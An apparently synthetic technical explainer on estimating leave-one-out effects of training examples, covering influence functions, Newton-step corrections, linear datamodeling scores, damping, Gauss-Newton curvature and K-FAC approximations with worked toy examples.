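# Influence functions and checkpoint-based training attribution: the assumptions behind leave-one-out estimates

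## What is a leave-one-out effect, and why estimate it?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets using a collection of examples. The leave-one-out (LOO) effect of an example is the change in a chosen output of the model when the model is retrained without that example. The output can be the model's error on a test question, the probability it gives to an answer, or any other number computed from the parameters. Estimating these effects is part of training data attribution, the study of how a model's behaviour depends on individual pieces of its training data.

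*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to statistics, in Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on deleting cases from a regression, where one bad data point can move a fitted line by any amount. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) points out that the jackknife, cross-validation and the bootstrap, all standard tools for judging uncertainty or expected error, also rely on leave-out effects. For present-day models, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, choosing training data, and crediting or paying the people who own the data as uses. An engineer looking at a wrong answer would like to know which training examples produced it, and the LOO effect gives that question a definite meaning, although it is hard to compute.

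### How training works

Take the smallest possible model, a single number $\theta$, and three training examples: 2, 4 and 9. Let the loss on an example $x$, the penalty for fitting it badly, be $(\theta - x)^2$. The training loss is the average penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[(\theta-2)^2 + (\theta-4)^2 + (\theta-9)^2\right].$$

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Here it has one entry, $2(\theta - 5)$, which is zero at $\theta = 5$, the mean of the examples and the lowest point of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. Here it is 2 for every value of $\theta$, so the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. The same terms apply to a language model, which has millions or billions of parameters and a loss that measures how badly it predicts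 the next piece of text.

Nobody can solve directly for the lowest point of a large network's loss. Engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a relative of it instead. SGD starts from some initial parameters, draws a small batch of examples, computes the average gradient $g_k$ of their losses, and takes a step downhill:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\, g_k.$$

The learning rate $\eta_k$ sets the length of the step. The random seed is the number that determines the computer's random choices, chiefly the initial parameters and the order of the batches. Most training programs also save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training.

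### Three targets under one name

Write $D$ for the training set, $z$ for the example in question, $\theta(D)$ for the parameters that training on $D$ produces, and $f$ for the chosen output. Then

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = f\big(\theta(D \setminus z)\big) - f\big(\theta(D)\big),$$

the output after removal minus the output before. If $f$ is a test loss, a positive value means that the model got worse without the example, so the example was helping. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, subtract in this order too, while Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, subtract the other way round. Signs also flip between papers because some report the effect of giving an example more weight, as Sindlinger and colleagues note of the original deep-learning formulation. Every effect below is after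 minus before, whatever the source's own convention.

The formula does not specify what $\theta(D)$ is. If $\theta(D)$ is the exact minimiser of the training loss, the formula gives the optimum effect. In the toy problem, with $\theta$ itself as the output, deleting the 9 moves the minimiser from 5 to 3, so the optimum effect is −2.

In real training runs, though, the result can depend on the order of the examples. Suppose SGD starts at $\theta = 0$ and makes one pass over the data, one example at a time, with a learning rate of 0.25. Each step then moves $\theta$ halfway towards the current example. In the order 2, 4, 9, the run ends at 5.75, or at 2.5 if it skips the step on the 9, a difference of −3.25. In the order 9, 4, 2, it ends at 3.125, or at 2 without that step, a difference of −1.125. Each difference is a same-run effect, which is the LOO effect with initialisation, batch order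 and all other randomness held fixed. The average effect, taken over all six possible orders, is −2.125.

If training had continued with a suitably shrinking learning rate, every order would have settled at 5 with the 9 and at 3 without it, so all three effects would be −2. When the loss has a single optimum and training reaches it, the seed doesn't affect the result. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, because their losses have many low points and training often stops before reaching any of them. Bae and colleagues conclude that the LOO effect is ambiguous in that case. The optimum effect may have no definite value, and the same-run effect can differ between seeds.

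Which target matters depends on the question. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish asking what an example did to this particular model, a same-run question, from asking what would happen if someone trained a new model without it, which calls for the average effect. They split the expected squared error of any prediction about a new run in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

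Here $\hat f$ is the predicted output, $f$ is the real one, and the expectation is over seeds. A better method can shrink the first term. The second term comes from the seed alone, so knowledge of the data cannot remove it. Fixing the seed makes it zero, so a same-run effect can in principle be predicted perfectly. A method that predicted same-run effects perfectly could also give the average effect, by averaging its predictions over many seeds, but a method that predicts the average perfectly may still be wrong about every individual run.

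Averaging over training runs can also miss a real change. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the mean prediction only modestly but sharply widened the spread of predictions between runs. That point looks fairly unimportant if we measure only the average effect.

### The price of measuring it

Measuring the LOO effect of every example in a set of $n$ takes one training run on the full data and $n$ more runs, each with a different example missing. If one run takes ten minutes, the retrainings for the 50,000 training examples in the image benchmark CIFAR-10 take about 347 days of computing. Averaging over 20 seeds brings the total to roughly a million runs, or 19 years. Spreading the runs over many machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time.

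Twenty seeds may be far too few. Random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that it takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models to measure one example's effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and $n/\sigma^2$ for the whole training set. Keeping all the retrained models makes it possible to compute the effects on any new test question without training again, but this requires storing $n+1$ copies of the parameters.

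Feldman and Zhang reduced the number of retraining runs with a method that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe in their survey. Each model trains on a random 70% of the data, and the estimate for an example compares the models trained with it to those trained without it. Every run therefore contributes to the estimate for every example. On CIFAR-10 they used 4,000 models instead of 50,000, but that is still far too many for a language model that its developer can barely afford to train once.

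### From deleting an example to nudging its weight

Derivative-based methods avoid the retraining altogether. They start by giving the example a weight $w$ that multiplies its loss during training. At $w = 1$ the example counts as usual, and at $w = 0$ it is absent. If $F(w)$ is the output of the model trained with that weight, the LOO effect is exactly $F(0) - F(1)$. Deletion is now one end of a continuous scale, and a derivative makes sense along it. Extending the slope at $w = 1$ in a straight line down to $w = 0$ gives

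$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = F(0) - F(1) \approx -F'(1).$$

Many papers write the weight as $1 + \varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon = -1$ means removal. The derivative $F'(1)$ is appealing because it describes the effect of small weight changes around a model that already exists, and might therefore be computed from that model or its training run.

The toy problem shows how much error the straight-line approximation introduces. With weight $w$ on the 9, the minimum is at $(6 + 9w)/(2 + w)$, whose slope at $w = 1$ is 4/3. Removing the 9 takes $w$ from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect is −1.33, while the true effect on the optimum is −2. The error is this large because the 9 is a third of the data. For the mean of $n$ numbers, the estimate is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true effect, so with a thousand examples it is only 0.1% too small.

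There is no such guarantee for a neural network. The extrapolation relies on $F$ being nearly linear between 1 and 0, and Ilyas and Engstrom warn that many standard training routines are not smooth in this sense. When doubling a small change in weight does not roughly double the change in output, the slope at $w = 1$ poorly predicts the effect of deletion, even when computed exactly. An estimate can thus be wrong because the method miscalculates the derivative or because $F$ is not close to a straight line.

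### Comparing estimates with retraining

Researchers usually judge estimates by correlation with the results of real retraining. For predictions $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and measured outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_m$ with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)(y_j - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2 \; \sum_j (y_j - \bar y)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks, with the smallest value replaced by 1, the next by 2 and so on, so it measures only how well the order matches. Predictions of 1, 2, 3, 4 for outcomes of 1, 2, 3, 100 have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.79. Neither correlation falls when all of a method's predictions are ten times too large. Such errors of scale occur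 in practice, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale two older methods' predictions before they could plot them beside the true losses.

The usual yardstick is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. It tests whether a method can predict what happens when much of the training set is missing:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets of the training data, each containing a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the examples.
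2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test example.
3. Predict each output from the individual scores. In the sign convention used here, the prediction is the full model's output plus the sum of the estimated LOO effects of all the missing examples.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and real outputs, then average over test examples.

Park and colleagues sum the scores of the examples that remain, with the opposite sign, which gives the same ranking. They estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough. Averaging out the effect of the random seed takes more training runs. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets with between 5 and 100 runs on each, so up to 10,000 runs for a single task. The number of runs still does not grow with the number of training examples, and removing many examples at once causes a change large enough to stand out from the noise.

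This more convenient approach measures the effect of removing many examples at once, rather than one. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a common setting, each subset of a 50,000-example training set lacks 25,000 examples, so *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) calls the ground truth "expected leave-some-out" retraining. The score also assumes that the effects of separate examples roughly add up, as *RL-IF* (2026) notes, but they often don't.

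Suppose two training examples are identical, and either is enough for the model to learn some fact. Let the output be 1 if the model has learned the fact and 0 if it has not. Deleting one copy doesn't change the output, so each copy's LOO effect is zero. Now suppose we train on a random half of the data instead. When a given copy is present, the output is always 1. When it is absent, the output is 1 only about half the time, because the other copy may also be missing. The additive score that best predicts these outcomes therefore assigns one half to each copy. A method that returned the true LOO effects would do worse on the LDS than one that returned one half for each copy.

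Errors in individual scores can also cancel when thousands of scores are summed, which makes a method look more accurate than it is. Conversely, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) observes that one wildly wrong score can greatly lower the LDS of an otherwise sound method. A high LDS is therefore indirect evidence about single removals. It is good evidence that a method tracks something real about the data, but much weaker evidence that any one LOO estimate is right.

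When Bae and colleagues removed a single example instead of a group, the correlation between predicted and measured effects fell sharply for every method they tried. The methods may not be responsible for the whole drop, because the measured effect of removing one example is mostly noise from the random seed unless it is averaged over a great many training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues likewise argue that the leave-one-out effect is noisy rather than impossible to predict.

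There are two families of methods for estimating the effect without retraining. The first uses only the final model. Its main member is the influence function, which computes the derivative $F'(1)$ from the gradients and the inverse Hessian at the final parameters, assuming that training has reached an optimum. The second uses individual training steps or saved checkpoints, so it can account for when an example appeared and how far training had progressed. This family includes unrolling, which differentiates the final model through every training step and is meant to estimate the same-run effect. It also includes TracIn, which sums products of training and test gradients along the run, but Hammoudeh and Lowd do not count TracIn among the estimators of the LOO effect.

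## When does an influence function equal the leave-one-out effect?

Influence functions are older than machine learning. They come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few bad data points can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimate as a function of the whole data distribution and studied its first derivative. Let $T(P)$ be the estimate that a distribution $P$ produces, and let $\delta_z$ be the distribution with all its probability on one point $z$. The influence of $z$ is then

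$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\,\delta_z\big) - T(P)}{\varepsilon},$$

the rate at which the estimate moves as a little probability shifts onto $z$. For the mean, this is $z$ minus the mean, so the influence grows without limit as the point moves away. For the median it stays bounded, which is why statisticians call the median robust.

Cook and Weisberg used similar ideas in regression, on data sets tiny by present standards. One model in their 1980 paper had 10 parameters and was fit to 24 examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning, with ways to compute it without writing out the full Hessian.

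### Deriving the formula

Write $\hat\theta$ for the trained parameters and $\ell(z, \theta)$ for the loss on example $z$. With $n$ training examples, giving $z$ a weight $w$ changes the training loss to

$$J_w(\theta) = J(\theta) + \frac{w-1}{n}\,\ell(z, \theta).$$

At $w = 0$ the term for $z$ cancels, and the remaining objective has the same minimiser as the loss on the other examples, because dividing by $n$ instead of $n - 1$ doesn't change where the minimum is. Koh and Liang write the change in weight as $\varepsilon = (w-1)/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$.

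This step assumes that the loss is a sum with one term per example. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) lists common losses for which this is false. Cox regression, a standard model of how long patients survive, compares each patient who died with the others still at risk at that time, so one patient can appear in many terms. Contrastive losses, which teach a model to place related items close together, compare each item with both related and unrelated ones. Some ranking losses score a whole list of items at once. In these cases, setting one term's weight to zero does not delete the example. Deng and colleagues use the general definition above, which does not need separate terms, but replace its limit with a finite difference. Their estimates closely match leave-one-out retraining on Cox regression, network embeddings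 and ranking, at up to a thousand times the speed.

Now let $\theta(w)$ be the parameters that training reaches when $z$ has weight $w$. If training ends at a minimum, the gradient there is zero:

$$\nabla J\big(\theta(w)\big) + \frac{w-1}{n}\,\nabla \ell\big(z, \theta(w)\big) = 0.$$

We assume here that the final model is a stationary point, meaning a point where the gradient is zero. Every minimum of a smooth loss is stationary, but so are maxima and saddle points. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

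The equation defines $\theta(w)$ only indirectly, so we use the implicit function theorem to study how $\theta(w)$ changes with $w$. If the loss has continuous second derivatives and the Hessian $H$ at $\hat\theta$ is invertible, then for every $w$ close enough to 1 the equation has exactly one solution near $\hat\theta$, and that solution changes smoothly with $w$. An invertible Hessian has no direction of zero curvature. If there were such a direction, a line of parameters might fit the data equally well, and the solution would not be unique.

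Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

$$\left[\nabla^2 J\big(\theta(w)\big) + \frac{w-1}{n}\,\nabla^2 \ell\big(z, \theta(w)\big)\right]\theta'(w) + \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell\big(z, \theta(w)\big) = 0.$$

At $w = 1$ the second term in the brackets disappears, which leaves

$$\theta'(1) = -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

The last step converts a change in parameters into a change in the output $f$. If $f$ is differentiable, the chain rule gives $F'(1) = \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top \theta'(1)$. The LOO effect is approximately $-F'(1)$, so

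$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

This step also relies on the straight-line approximation from $w = 1$ to $w = 0$.

Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would be a dot product between two gradients. If $f$ is a test loss and the gradients point the same way, reducing the loss on $z$ also reduces the test loss, so removing $z$ should increase it. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions of low curvature, in which changing the parameters raises the loss on the other training examples only slightly.

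Including the inverse Hessian can reverse the sign of an estimate. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and calculated influences on one image of a 7, with and without the inverse Hessian. Without it, every 7 in the training set appeared helpful and every 1 harmful. This always happens because pixel values are never negative, so neither is the dot product of two images. Many 7s appeared harmful once the inverse Hessian was included.

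Forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters. Koh and Liang instead solve for the vector $H^{-1}\nabla f$ using only Hessian-vector products. The same vector can be reused for every training example, so each additional estimate requires only that example's gradient and a dot product.

### From a derivative to a removal

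The derivative requires weaker assumptions than the LOO interpretation. For $\theta'(1)$ to exist and have the value above, the loss must be a sum over examples and have continuous second derivatives, and the Hessian must be invertible.

Influence estimates can be badly wrong when the loss has no second derivative at some points. Koh and Liang tested a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss consists of two straight lines meeting at a corner. The second derivative is zero on both lines, so it doesn't indicate how close an example is to the corner. For the 100 most influential training images, the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removal. Koh and Liang then rounded off the corner slightly when computing influences but kept the trained weights. The new predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining on the original loss.

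Most derivations also assume that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards along every line and so has at most one minimum. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, still state the assumption in this form. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, prove that the derivative does not need it. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the gradient is continuously differentiable and that the Hessian at $\hat\theta$ is non-singular, which is another word for invertible. Then for every small enough change $\varepsilon$ in an example's weight, there is exactly one nearby point $\Theta(\varepsilon)$ where the gradient of the reweighted loss equals the original gradient at $\hat\theta$. This point moves at the familiar rate:

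$$\Theta'(0) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

If $\hat\theta$ is a stationary point, each $\Theta(\varepsilon)$ is a stationary point of the reweighted loss. If $\hat\theta$ is a local minimum with an invertible Hessian, $\Theta(\varepsilon)$ is also a local minimum for small enough $\varepsilon$. A neural network's loss can therefore have a well-defined influence function even though it is not convex. When the Hessian is singular, Schioppa and colleagues hold the parameters fixed along the flat directions and apply the theorem to the remaining directions. The more common remedy is damping, which changes the quantity being estimated.

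The theorem doesn't even require the model to have finished training, because the gradient only has to keep its original value. But nobody retrains a model until its gradient matches some leftover value, so the derivative at an unfinished model doesn't describe retraining. Koh and Liang offer a partial defence of using the formula anyway. Suppose we change the weight of $z$ by $\varepsilon$ and take one step of Newton's method, which jumps to the lowest point of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If $g_0$ is the leftover gradient, the step is approximately

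$$-H^{-1}g_0 \;-\; \varepsilon\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

The first term is the same for every training example, and the second is $\varepsilon$ times the influence function. We can therefore still use the influence function to compare examples when the model is close to a minimum, although it leaves out the first term, which is the change that further training would cause anyway.

Reading the derivative as a LOO effect also requires that retraining end at the nearby stationary point. Schioppa and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't guarantee this. A strictly convex loss does guarantee it if the optimiser converges, because the loss has no other stationary point. Suppose a loss has two valleys, with their lowest points at $-1$ and $1$, and the trained model is at $1$. Removing an example might move that valley's lowest point to $1.02$, and the influence function could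 predict this change correctly. But if retraining ends in the other valley, the real change is about $-2$. Which valley it reaches depends on the initialisation and batch order, which are not in the influence function's formula.

The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the neighbourhood of $\varepsilon = 0$ that it covers, so full removal, at $\varepsilon = -1/n$, could lie outside it. This is less likely with a large training set, because the step is very small, but still possible. Even inside the neighbourhood, the formula is a linear approximation, and the solution may not change linearly with $\varepsilon$.

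### Correcting the curvature with one Newton step

Part of this bend has a simple cause, which is that removing an example also removes its contribution to the Hessian. Let $A = nH$ be the sum of all the examples' Hessians at $\hat\theta$, let $H_z$ be the Hessian of the removed example's loss, and let $g = \nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ be its gradient. All the gradients sum to zero at $\hat\theta$, so those of the remaining examples sum to $-g$. One Newton step on the remaining data therefore gives

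$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{NS}} - \hat\theta = (A - H_z)^{-1} g,$$

whereas the influence function gives

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{IF}} - \hat\theta = A^{-1} g.$$

The influence function still includes the removed example's curvature, while the Newton step subtracts it. In the toy problem with the numbers 2, 4 and 9, removing the 9 means $g = -8$, $A = 6$ and $H_z = 2$. The influence function gives $-8/6$, the same $-1.33$ as before, and the Newton step gives $-8/4 = -2$, the true effect. The Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss. For other losses it leaves an error, because it uses the curvature at $\hat\theta$ and the curvature changes between there and the new minimum.

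Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class from a weighted sum of features, shows the size of the correction. *Rescaled Influence Functions* gives the relation for one removed example with features $x$ and predicted probability $\hat y$:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{NS}} - \hat\theta = \frac{1}{1-h}\,A^{-1}g, \qquad h = \hat y\,(1-\hat y)\,x^\top A^{-1} x.$$

The number $h$ is the example's leverage, the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that comes from the example itself. It lies between 0 and 1, so the influence function is always smaller than the Newton step. Without regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), the examples' leverages add up to the number of parameters $d$, so they average $d/n$. With a hundred examples per parameter, the typical correction is about 1%. With two, the average leverage is one half, and an example with that leverage gets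 an influence score half as large as its Newton step. Because leverage differs between examples, the correction can also change their ranking.

Pregibon reported in 1981 that the Newton step was accurate for single deletions in logistic regression. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that when groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data were removed, influence function predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects but consistently underestimated them. The Newton step's predictions were close to the actual effects, with more error on a diabetes data set than on the others.

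The experiments in *Rescaled Influence Functions* support the leverage explanation. On film reviews represented by 512 features, influence functions did well when examples greatly outnumbered features and got worse as the researchers reduced the data set. On dog and fish images with 2,048 features and only 1,800 training examples, they became accurate only under strong regularisation. This fits the formula, since a regularisation penalty adds curvature that remains when an example is removed. One experiment tested single removals directly by adding a mislabelled image to the training data and then removing it. Influence functions tended to underestimate how much this changed the prediction for that image, while the corrected scores came much closer.

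The Newton step usually takes more computation than the influence function, because each removal needs a new inverse Hessian. For logistic regression and similar models, the factor $1/(1-h)$ lets us compute the step from the original inverse, so there is little reason to use the uncorrected formula.

### Error bounds for convex losses

Good results on a handful of data sets do not show when the Newton step must be accurate. Earlier proofs relied on global strong convexity, which requires the curvature to stay above some fixed positive amount everywhere in parameter space. When $k$ examples are removed, they bound the distance between the Newton estimate and the retrained parameters by a quantity of order

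$$C_{\mathrm{Lip}}\,C_{\mathrm{op}}^3\,k^2\,C_\ell^2.$$

Here $C_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ limits how quickly the Hessian changes, $C_\ell$ is the length of the largest single-example gradient, and $1/C_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the minimum curvature.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025; accepted at ICML 2026) shows why this bound is of little use even for logistic regression. As the parameters grow, predictions approach 0 or 1 and the curvature falls exponentially towards zero, so it has no positive lower bound that holds for all parameter values. A regularisation penalty of strength $\lambda$ restores one, but the bound on the error then scales as $1/\lambda^3$. At the usual $\lambda$ of about $d/n$, the error bound is of order $k^2n/d^2$, so it gets looser as the training set grows, even though the estimates get more accurate in practice.

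They replace the global assumption with conditions on a small region. Let $B(\theta)$ be the sum of the remaining examples' Hessians at $\theta$, and let $s$ be the Newton step from $\hat\theta$. With ordinary distances (their theorem also allows distances that stretch some directions), the conditions are:

1. Within a radius $r$ of the Newton estimate, the curvature of the remaining loss is at least $1/C_{\mathrm{op}}$ in every direction.
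2. Everywhere on the line from $\hat\theta$ to the Newton estimate, $\lVert (B(\theta) - B(\hat\theta))\,s \rVert \le C_h$. The Hessian may change along the step, but only by a limited amount in the direction of the step.
3. The product $C_h C_{\mathrm{op}}$ is less than $r$.

The remaining loss then has a local minimum $\theta_{\mathrm{loc}}$ with

$$\lVert \theta_{\mathrm{loc}} - \hat\theta_{\mathrm{NS}} \rVert \le C_h\,C_{\mathrm{op}}.$$

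In the proof, the gradient at the end of the step would be zero if the Hessian did not change along the step. The Hessian does change, which leaves a gradient of at most $C_h$. Inside the region, moving one unit in any direction raises the slope in that direction by at least $1/C_{\mathrm{op}}$. Over a distance of $C_h C_{\mathrm{op}}$, the slope therefore rises by at least $C_h$, which is enough to cancel the leftover gradient. The minimum must therefore lie within that distance of the end of the step.

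If the remaining loss is convex, this local minimum is also the global one, and the bound applies to the retrained model. We can check the conditions without knowing the retrained parameters, because they concern only the area around an estimate that we can calculate. If the loss isn't convex, the theorem shows only that a minimum exists nearby, and an optimiser may not find it. Schioppa and colleagues left the same gap open.

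To get concrete error rates, Rubinstein and Hopkins analysed logistic regression with $d$ independent, normally distributed features, assuming that $n$ is much larger than both $d^2$ and $k^2$. Their rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Distance in parameters | Average over random removals | Worst-case removal |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2 + kd)/n^2$ |
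| Influence function to Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2 + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

For a single removal, the Newton error is of order $d/n^2$ and the influence function's error is of order $d^{3/2}/n^2$. One example's gradient has a length of about $\sqrt d$ and the summed Hessian is of order $n$, so removing the example moves the parameters by about $\sqrt d/n$. Relative to that change, the error is about $d/n$ for the influence function, in line with the average leverage, and about $\sqrt d/n$ for the Newton step. With 100 features and a million examples, these relative errors are on the order of 0.01% and 0.001%. In this setting the influence function is very nearly equal to the LOO effect, and the Newton step makes little practical difference for single examples.

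The correction matters more when the number of features is closer to the number of examples, where the proof does not apply. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the behaviour to change abruptly there. In one of their simulations, with $n = 65{,}536$ and $d = 512$ (twice $\sqrt n$), the Newton step was still much more accurate than the influence function, especially when they removed many examples.

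They also found a correction for random groups that takes little compute. It sums the Newton estimates for the individual examples and multiplies the total by $n/(n-k)$. In their setting, this is about as accurate as a full Newton step. The factor is the same for every subset of a given size, so it would not change a method's LDS.

### A direct comparison with retraining

Koh and Liang tested the basic formula by removing training examples and retraining. Their model was a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST images to sort handwritten digits into ten classes. They chose an arbitrary test image that the model had misclassified and calculated every training image's influence on its loss. They then took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects in either direction, removed them one at a time, retrained the model after each removal, and compared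 the actual change in loss with the prediction. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, and Koh and Liang report the same pattern for other test images.

They solved for the inverse-Hessian product exactly in this test, but a faster approximation that samples one training image at a time also worked well. It used ten repetitions of 5,000 steps, which in total drew fewer images than the training set contains. Even a single repetition, though noisier, identified the most influential images.

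This is good evidence that the formula works when its assumptions hold, and the test was set up to satisfy them. The logistic loss is smooth and is a sum over examples. The regularisation penalty makes it strictly convex, so there is only one minimum. The optimiser, L-BFGS, is well suited to finding that minimum precisely, and each removal took away only one example in 55,000. However, the comparison included only images with large predicted effects, so it could not reveal an image that the formula wrongly scored as unimportant.

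Koh and Liang also tried a small convolutional neural network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged and whose loss was not convex. With damping, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. But they retrained this network from its trained parameters rather than from scratch. This warm start makes the new model much more likely to stay close to the old one, so we can't tell from this result whether a fresh training run would also end up close to it.

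## What do influence functions estimate on neural networks?

Nobody can apply the exact influence-function formula to a large neural network. The image classifier ResNet-50 has 25.5 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 650 trillion entries. The loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which violates the formula's assumption of a minimum with an invertible Hessian. Researchers use approximations instead, some of which change the quantity being estimated.

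### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Damping replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. Along a direction with curvature $c$, the original formula divides by $c$ and the damped formula divides by $c + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a common setting, a direction of curvature 1 contributes almost as much as before, and one of curvature 0.001 contributes half as much. In a flat direction, the formula now divides by 0.001 instead of zero. Damping makes the matrix invertible if $\lambda$ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative curvature.

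In return, the formula now describes a different training problem. The damped formula is the influence function for the training loss plus a penalty,

$$J(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2,$$

which adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction and discourages the model from moving away from its trained parameters. In the toy problem with the examples 2, 4 and 9, the curvature is 2, so damping of 2 halves the estimated effect of removing the 9, from −1.33 to −0.67.

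A second change deals with downward curvature. Write $y_i(\theta)$ for the network's outputs on training input $i$ and $L_i(y)$ for the loss as a function of those outputs. By the chain rule, the Hessian for one example has two parts:

$$\nabla^2_\theta L_i = J_i^\top \big(\nabla_y^2 L_i\big) J_i \;+\; \sum_k \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial y_{i,k}}\,\nabla^2_\theta\, y_{i,k}.$$

Here $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The first part comes from the curvature of the loss in the outputs, and the second from the curvature of the network. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the average of the first part over the training data. Squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, are both convex in the outputs, so $G$ never has negative curvature.

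Suppose a one-parameter network outputs $\theta^2$, the target is 1 and the loss is $(\theta^2 - 1)^2$. At $\theta = 0.5$, the second derivative of the loss is −1, while the Gauss-Newton value is 2. At $\theta = 1$, where the network fits the target exactly, both are 8. Using $G$ means treating the network as linear in its parameters, and this approximation matters most when the model still makes large errors on its training data.

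$G$ still needs damping because it has at most one direction of positive curvature for each output on each training example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so $G$ has at most 500,000 such directions. For ResNet-50, that would leave at least 25 million flat directions.

### Inverting a matrix that is too large to store

Iterative solvers compute $A^{-1}b$ without forming $A$ explicitly, where $A$ is the damped curvature matrix and $b$ is the gradient we want to multiply by its inverse. The conjugate gradient method (CG) minimizes $\tfrac12 v^\top A v - b^\top v$, which is lowest at $v = A^{-1}b$. Each step needs one product of $A$ with a vector, which takes a pass through the training data. In exact arithmetic, CG reaches the minimum in at most as many steps as there are parameters, but in practice users stop it much sooner.

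LiSSA, the "linear time stochastic second-order algorithm", is cheaper per step because it estimates $A$ from a small random batch. It starts at $v_0 = b$ and repeats

$$v_{j+1} = b + \left(I - \tfrac{1}{\sigma}A\right)v_j,$$

where $\sigma$ is a scale large enough to keep the sequence from blowing up. The answer is $v_T/\sigma$ after $T$ steps. Along a direction of damped curvature $c$, ignoring the noise from sampling, it equals

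$$\frac{1 - (1 - c/\sigma)^{T+1}}{c}$$

times the matching part of $b$, compared with $1/c$ for the exact inverse. Steep directions converge quickly and flat ones slowly. With $\sigma = 10$, $\lambda = 0.001$ and 5,000 steps, an otherwise flat direction reaches only 39% of its final value. Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes the matrix small enough to invert directly. It ignores curvature that links different layers of the network. Within a fully connected layer, one example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its output. K-FAC then replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

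$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes ss^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[ss^\top\big].$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For cross-entropy, the left side is the layer's part of $G$ if we compute $s$ with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The two sides are equal when $aa^\top$ and $ss^\top$ are uncorrelated, but training doesn't guarantee this. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature block has a trillion entries. Each factor has a million entries, and we can invert the factors separately because the inverse of their Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of their inverses.

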